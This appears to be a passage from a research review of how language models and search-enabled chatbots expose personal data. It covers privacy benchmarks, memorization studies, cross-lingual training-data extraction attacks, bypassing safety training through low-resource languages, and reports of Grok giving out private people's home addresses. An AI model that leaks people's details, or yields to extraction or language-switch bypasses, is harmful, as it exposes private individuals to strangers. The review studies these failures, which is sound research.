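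GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 43.9%. Qwen-3 32B had a violation rate of 69.1% and completeness of 57.6%. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks with one response each, and to 25.1% with five responses each. Privacy prompts didn't solve the problem, because models given these prompts tended to share everything or nothing.

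More reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175 before deciding whether to share a detail. The models became more cautious in general. Their answers became more private by an average of 9.85 percentage points, but two of the three also shared less of what they should have.

Some newer results are better. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that handle a user's messages, calendar and other apps. Each of the 117 scenarios contained information the agent should include in a message and information it should leave out. The agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios on average, but Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in only 13.7%. It refused 1.7% of the tasks and included everything necessary in 81.2%, so it was mostly selecting the right information. Another agent leaked in 18.8%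 of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so it leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted (18.8 / 58.1).

Goel and Gurevych used an automated search to find scenarios that made other models leak, so these rates can be used to compare agents in such scenarios but don't estimate everyday leakage. Even so, Opus 4.7's result suggests that Brown and colleagues' view that models can't judge context is now too pessimistic.

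Training can help too. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had a violation rate of about 26% after 48 CIMemories tasks, and a new training method kept the rate below 5%. A low violation rate alone doesn't show that a model still shares what each task needs. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that the model still decides what to share after such training, so nothing outside it enforces the norm.

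All of these tests need an answer key, but people disagree about norms. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues had GPT-5 label the details from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. This removes many disputed cases, but GPT-5 was also one of the models they tested. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers often use the theory's vocabulary but fix the norms in advance, based on laws, surveys or their own judgment.

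The larger limitation for Ruth and Colin is that these tests put the personal data in the model's input, often with more context than a model has for a memorized detail. Most also concern the user's own details. *IDP-Bench* (2026) extends such tests to information involving several people, but Ruth isn't part of the conversation.

None of the tests varied how often a detail appeared in the training data, so they can't show whether models distinguish proper from improper requests equally well for rare and common details. Testing that would require both kinds of request at every frequency, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if every request were improper.

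### Risks that don't depend on memorization

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers give memorization too much attention. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorization of training data or cryptographic protection for users' chats. Fewer than 8% dealt with leaks through agents, inferring personal traits or gathering scattered facts.

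The 92% combines two subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the research concerns memorization alone. A count of papers also can't show which risks do the most harm, so Mireshghallah and Li rely on case studies for that. In one, ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web at length, found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Some websites ask for a pet's name as a security question for recovering a password.

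A search tool can find a detail that appears only once on the web, and Ruth's number is on the choir's page. Deduplication and differential privacy would make no difference, and the rarity of her number would protect her only if the search missed the page. Refusal could still protect her if the model applied it to search results as well as to memorized data.

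## Which people are left least protected

Outsiders usually can't look up how often a real person's details appear in the training data, so studies of real people use rough substitutes, such as how many people read a person's Wikipedia page or whether someone remembers seeing a detail online.

### Well-known and lesser-known people

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) measured how much models had memorized about 100 people with a strong web presence and 100 with a weak one. All 200 have entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Staufer judged web presence by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The test, called WikiMem, covered each person's occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship.

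The models didn't answer questions in this test. Staufer put the true value and 100 false ones into the same sentence, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", and calculated the model's loss on each version. A model may find "Paris" a likely birthplace for anyone with a French name, so Staufer repeated the calculation with similar-looking names. With the settings in the paper, the score for a value v simplifies to

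s(v) = average loss with v and similar names − loss with v and the real name.

A fact counted as memorized if the true value scored highest in all 11 wordings of the sentence. By this measure, LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When the true value had to score highest in only one wording, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%.

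Every model had memorized more about the well-known group, but the amount varied widely between models. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had memorized none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with three for the much smaller LLaMA model. Staufer suspects that Mistral's developers filtered or deduplicated the training data.

Fine-tuning the models as assistants raised the rates for every kind of fact except sex or gender, where they fell almost to zero. Staufer suggests that developers may have added safety constraints for that attribute. The test compares probabilities without generating replies, so it can't show whether the models would refuse to state these facts. It shows that training a model as an assistant can preserve or even strengthen most of its associations with a person.

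Even the lesser-known people in this test are far better documented than Ruth, who has no Wikidata entry. The five facts are also ones a public biography would normally include. The results therefore support a link between web presence and memorization, but they don't show how much models memorize about private people.

### What a model can tell about ordinary people

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 residents of 19 EU countries tested what GPT-4o associated with their names. They chose from 50 features, such as eye color and employer, and judged whether the model's answers were right. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the features.

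This is less alarming than it sounds, because the 11 include the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight people who asked, and awards received, which is based on three people. The table compares accuracy with the share of participants who had seen the information online or put it there.

| Feature | GPT-4o correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|
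| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 72% | 33% |
| Residence | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition (9 people) | 0% | 33% |
| Phone number (4 people) | 0% | 50% |

GPT-4o did best on features with few possible values or a strong link to a person's name. It got only two of 30 occupations right, although most participants' occupations were online. The test tended to shorten answers to one word, which may have lowered this score. Accuracy was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among those who thought it didn't.

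Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing can't fully explain GPT-4o's accuracy, because the model was also fairly accurate for less common traits such as blue eyes. But some of their prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, and few eye colors besides blue start with "Bl". The random letter pairs in the other prompts always included a vowel, so none of them could be "Bl". The hint may therefore account for much of the accuracy on uncommon traits.

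Accuracy was 60.8% for information that participants had seen or posted online and 32.2% for other information. This gap could reflect memorization, but the features most often online included sex or gender and native language, which are also among the easiest to guess.

Dates of birth are better evidence because a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. When Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o, at least 83% of the birth dates it selected for 100 famous people were correct, compared with 4% for the ordinary participants. This gap fits the controlled experiments on frequency, although nobody counted how often these people's birth dates appeared in the training data.

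A correct answer alone doesn't show how the model produced it. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, a follow-up by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), explains that a model may have memorized a record, combined several indirect clues, inferred a trait from the context or relied on what is true of most people. The distinction matters for protection because deduplication can make a memorized phone number harder to recall, but it can't stop a model from inferring that someone called João speaks Portuguese.

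Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, yet 72% wanted models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. The 4% figure is probably low because of what they chose to test. In a separate survey, people were most worried about a model revealing their phone number, home or medical condition, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users checked their phone number, and fewer than 3% a medical condition.

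### Private people with widely copied details

If a chatbot can't search the web, Colin is probably among the people at greatest risk, because his number is private but appears often enough for a model to recall it. A famous person's most repeated details, such as a birth date, are usually public already, and their private details may appear only rarely.

This is an inference from separate studies, because none has tested people like Colin as a group. His obscurity might help him, since some models often decline to discuss people they don't recognize. Gemma-4-12B was about four times as likely to answer questions about well-known athletes as about obscure ones. But in Noor and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-2B's recall rose nearly tenfold when the number of copies rose from two to ten. Nobody has measured whether both effects apply to phone numbers in the same model. If they do, the extra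 copies would expose Colin more than his obscurity would protect him.

People named in leaked or published archives could be in a similar position. Emails repeat signatures and contact details, and often mention people who never wrote to the archive's owner. The best evidence comes from the Enron emails, from which DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models have revealed addresses.

But researchers have copied and studied the Enron emails for two decades, so a newer archive may have far fewer copies on the web. Developers might also filter it out before training. Hong and colleagues found passport numbers and résumés in a web dataset, which shows that sensitive documents get through, but not that models can recall them. No study has compared people in leaked archives with other people whose details appear equally often.

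### Names that detectors miss

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models detect personal details that need masking. They collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, medical syndrome, mineral or bacterium. "Albanir", for example, is a rare Brazilian name that resembles "Albania".

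Researchers put each name into short passages where it could refer to a person or a thing, then asked 12 models to find the personal details. The models found 20% to 40% fewer of these names than of popular American first names. Even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20% of them. In a test of Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to summarize conversations without identifying people, such names were up to four times as likely to remain in the summaries when the conversation contained text resembling an instruction.

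These results are good evidence that automatic masking protects some people less than others because of their names. The size of the gap in ordinary documents is less certain, because Pham and colleagues chose ambiguous passages. A phone number has a recognizable format, so a tool might mask Albanir's number even if it missed the name. Illnesses and jobs have no such format, and they identify someone only if the person's name remains.

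A tool that misses some names when removing personal data can also change how often people's details appear in the training data. If it misses Albanir in every document but removes most mentions of someone called Williams, the training data will contain more copies of Albanir's details, even if both people appeared equally often on the web.

Refusal might fail in a similar way if a model mistook Albanir for a place. Pham and colleagues tested whether models could detect names, but did not test whether they refused requests about people.

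### Requests in other languages

Nazare, Profico and colleagues tested whether models reveal details from English web pages when prompted in another language, in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026). They took the text that came before email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles and translated it into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They found none of 600 sampled translations online, so the models had probably not trained on the translated text.

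Llama 3.2 3B produced 388 of 3,000 phone numbers when given the original English passages, 111 when given the French translations and 55 when given the German ones. GPT-J, which was trained mostly on English text, produced 495 with the English passages, 18 with the French and 5 with the German. A model trained on more languages may therefore be more likely to reveal the same number whichever language the request is in.

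The researchers didn't run the same test on details the models had never seen, so some of the email addresses and Twitter handles may have been guesses. Phone numbers are harder to guess, although a passage may include a similar number. For email addresses and Twitter handles, rephrasing the English passage cut correct outputs to between a quarter and a third of the original number, and rephrasing it in another language cut them to about a tenth. A stranger who knows only a name would probably get even less.

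None of this measures refusal. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training could be bypassed by using languages with little training data. If the same is true of privacy refusals, anyone whose details the model has memorized could be exposed, whatever language they speak, because a stranger can choose the language of the request.

Speakers of less common languages may still face particular risks, but the evidence on extraction is mixed. All of the personal details in this experiment came from English pages, so it doesn't settle the question. Audits also cover these speakers poorly. The tool that Staufer and colleagues tested works only in English and in the Latin alphabet.

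### When a chatbot can look people up

Web search removes much of the protection that people get from being rare in the training data. A chatbot that finds Ruth's number on the choir's page doesn't need to recall it, so leakage depends mostly on how often the chatbot answers such requests instead of refusing.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search by asking models to profile 30 consenting researchers, given only each person's name and main affiliation. The researchers then checked whether the stated facts were true and about the right person.

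| Model | Refused, without → with search | Facts correct, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 70.6% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 96.7% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 2.8% |

These models produced no correct facts without search, so their refusals protected little. None of them refused when they had search, even though refusing could then have prevented real disclosures. Many of the refusals without search may have been admissions that the model had no information, in which case search removed the reason for refusing. Chen and colleagues didn't separate those replies from refusals on privacy grounds.

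They also built an automated system that searched repeatedly and combined what it found. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it produced an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. Human experts found about 15 facts per person, all correct, in roughly 18 minutes.

Published researchers are unusually easy to look up, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. This time the system used GPT-4.1, which never refused, and found about 68 valid facts per person. The volunteers checked the results and confirmed 92% of the facts.

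Some of the information didn't appear on any single page. For one volunteer, the system correctly inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. A system could expose such conclusions even if they never appeared in its training data.

A privacy prompt offered almost no protection in this system. It blocked no steps with three of the four models, and with GPT-4o it blocked one step 6.88% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the results show why a model's refusal rate without search may not hold once the developer adds search.

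Reporters have found that public chatbots differ widely in whether they give out home addresses. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré describes giving xAI's Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok returned current home addresses for ten of them and outdated addresses for seven, and it flatly declined only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, citing privacy.

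The OECD lists the episode in a monitor of AI incidents as *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025). Dupré suggests that Grok was drawing on websites that collect and republish people's addresses. The same websites were open to the other chatbots, so if Dupré is right, Grok differed from them in whether it would answer.

The other chatbots' refusals may protect people less reliably than they appear to. EPIC, a US privacy organization, found that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused at first when asked for "someone's home address". But the request named nobody, so the chatbots had no address to withhold. ChatGPT also gave the Gizmodo reporter his old contact details several months after declining Dupré's requests.

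Search also changes who is easiest to expose. Chen and colleagues point out that a distinctive name or username helps connect someone's pages across websites, while connecting the pages of someone with a name like John Smith takes much more work. But people with common names can still be exposed by a request about a stranger. In about a dozen of Dupré's tests, Grok returned addresses or other details for the wrong people, often others with similar names.

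When a chatbot can search and rarely refuses, the least protected person may be someone with a distinctive name and a findable page whom a stranger using the chatbot wants to know about. Ruth could fit that description as easily as Colin.

### Access, erasure and name blocks

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organization what personal data it holds about them and ask it to correct or erase that data. These rights are easier to apply to a search engine, which can remove a particular page from the results for a person's name, than to a language model, which has no separate entry for each person that its developer can delete.

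Regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it doesn't, because training turns text into fragments of words and abstract numbers. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reject this argument because encrypted text is also unreadable to people but remains personal data for anyone with the key. They accept that Hamburg may be right when a person has no online presence or a prompt isn't specific enough to identify anyone.

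The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a position between these views in its Opinion 28/2024. In Staufer's summary, the Board says that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Developers must assess whether someone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used.

A test on randomly chosen people could miss the few whose details are common, like Colin's. Staufer suggests that data may count as accessible under the GDPR if a test succeeds with any one wording, which would make the looser WikiMem measure more relevant than the strict one. A regulator would also have to decide whether getting past a refusal counts as a method someone is reasonably likely to use.

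A developer may respond to an erasure request by blocking a name. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, asked OpenAI to erase his data after ChatGPT told people that he was dead. According to Binns and Edwards, Hanff reported that OpenAI instead filtered his name so that ChatGPT would not respond to prompts that mentioned him. He considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete the models, which it apparently did not do.

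A name block can reduce the answer rate to nearly zero for requests that contain the name, whether the person's details are rare or common, but it only covers people who have asked for one. The data remains in the weights, and a request that describes a person without naming them may get past the filter. A block can also suppress accurate public information and affect other people with the same name.

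Actual unlearning can also fail to protect data. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English typically remained in Spanish or Chinese. In Wei, Li and colleagues' experiment, removing data left a stronger trace of rare details. Borkar and colleagues found that removal can also make other people's details easier to extract.

Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers send erasure requests to websites, which took down the original pages and copies of them. This prevents a chatbot from finding those pages through web search and may keep them out of future training data, but it doesn't change models already trained.

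### People who don't know they are in the data

All of these remedies depend on someone realizing that there may be something to remove. Three-quarters of the volunteers in Chen and colleagues' study discovered information that others had published without their consent, with the help of a system designed to find it. Nearly 70% of Staufer and Morehouse's participants had questions about filing an erasure request. Many wanted to know how to submit one, how long it would take, what it would cost or what evidence they would need.

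Ruth may not know that the choir's contact list is public, let alone that a developer has copied it. She could send an access request to every developer she had heard of, but each would have to work out which records were about her and not another Ruth Feld. To help them, she might have to give them more personal data than the choir's page contains.

Testing the chatbot herself wouldn't settle whether it has memorized Ruth's number. If it gives the wrong number, a different prompt might still produce the right one. If it refuses, she still can't tell. Hanff knew to complain because ChatGPT had made a false statement about him. A model that consistently refuses protects Ruth from strangers, but it also keeps her from seeing the evidence she would need to ask for her number to be erased.
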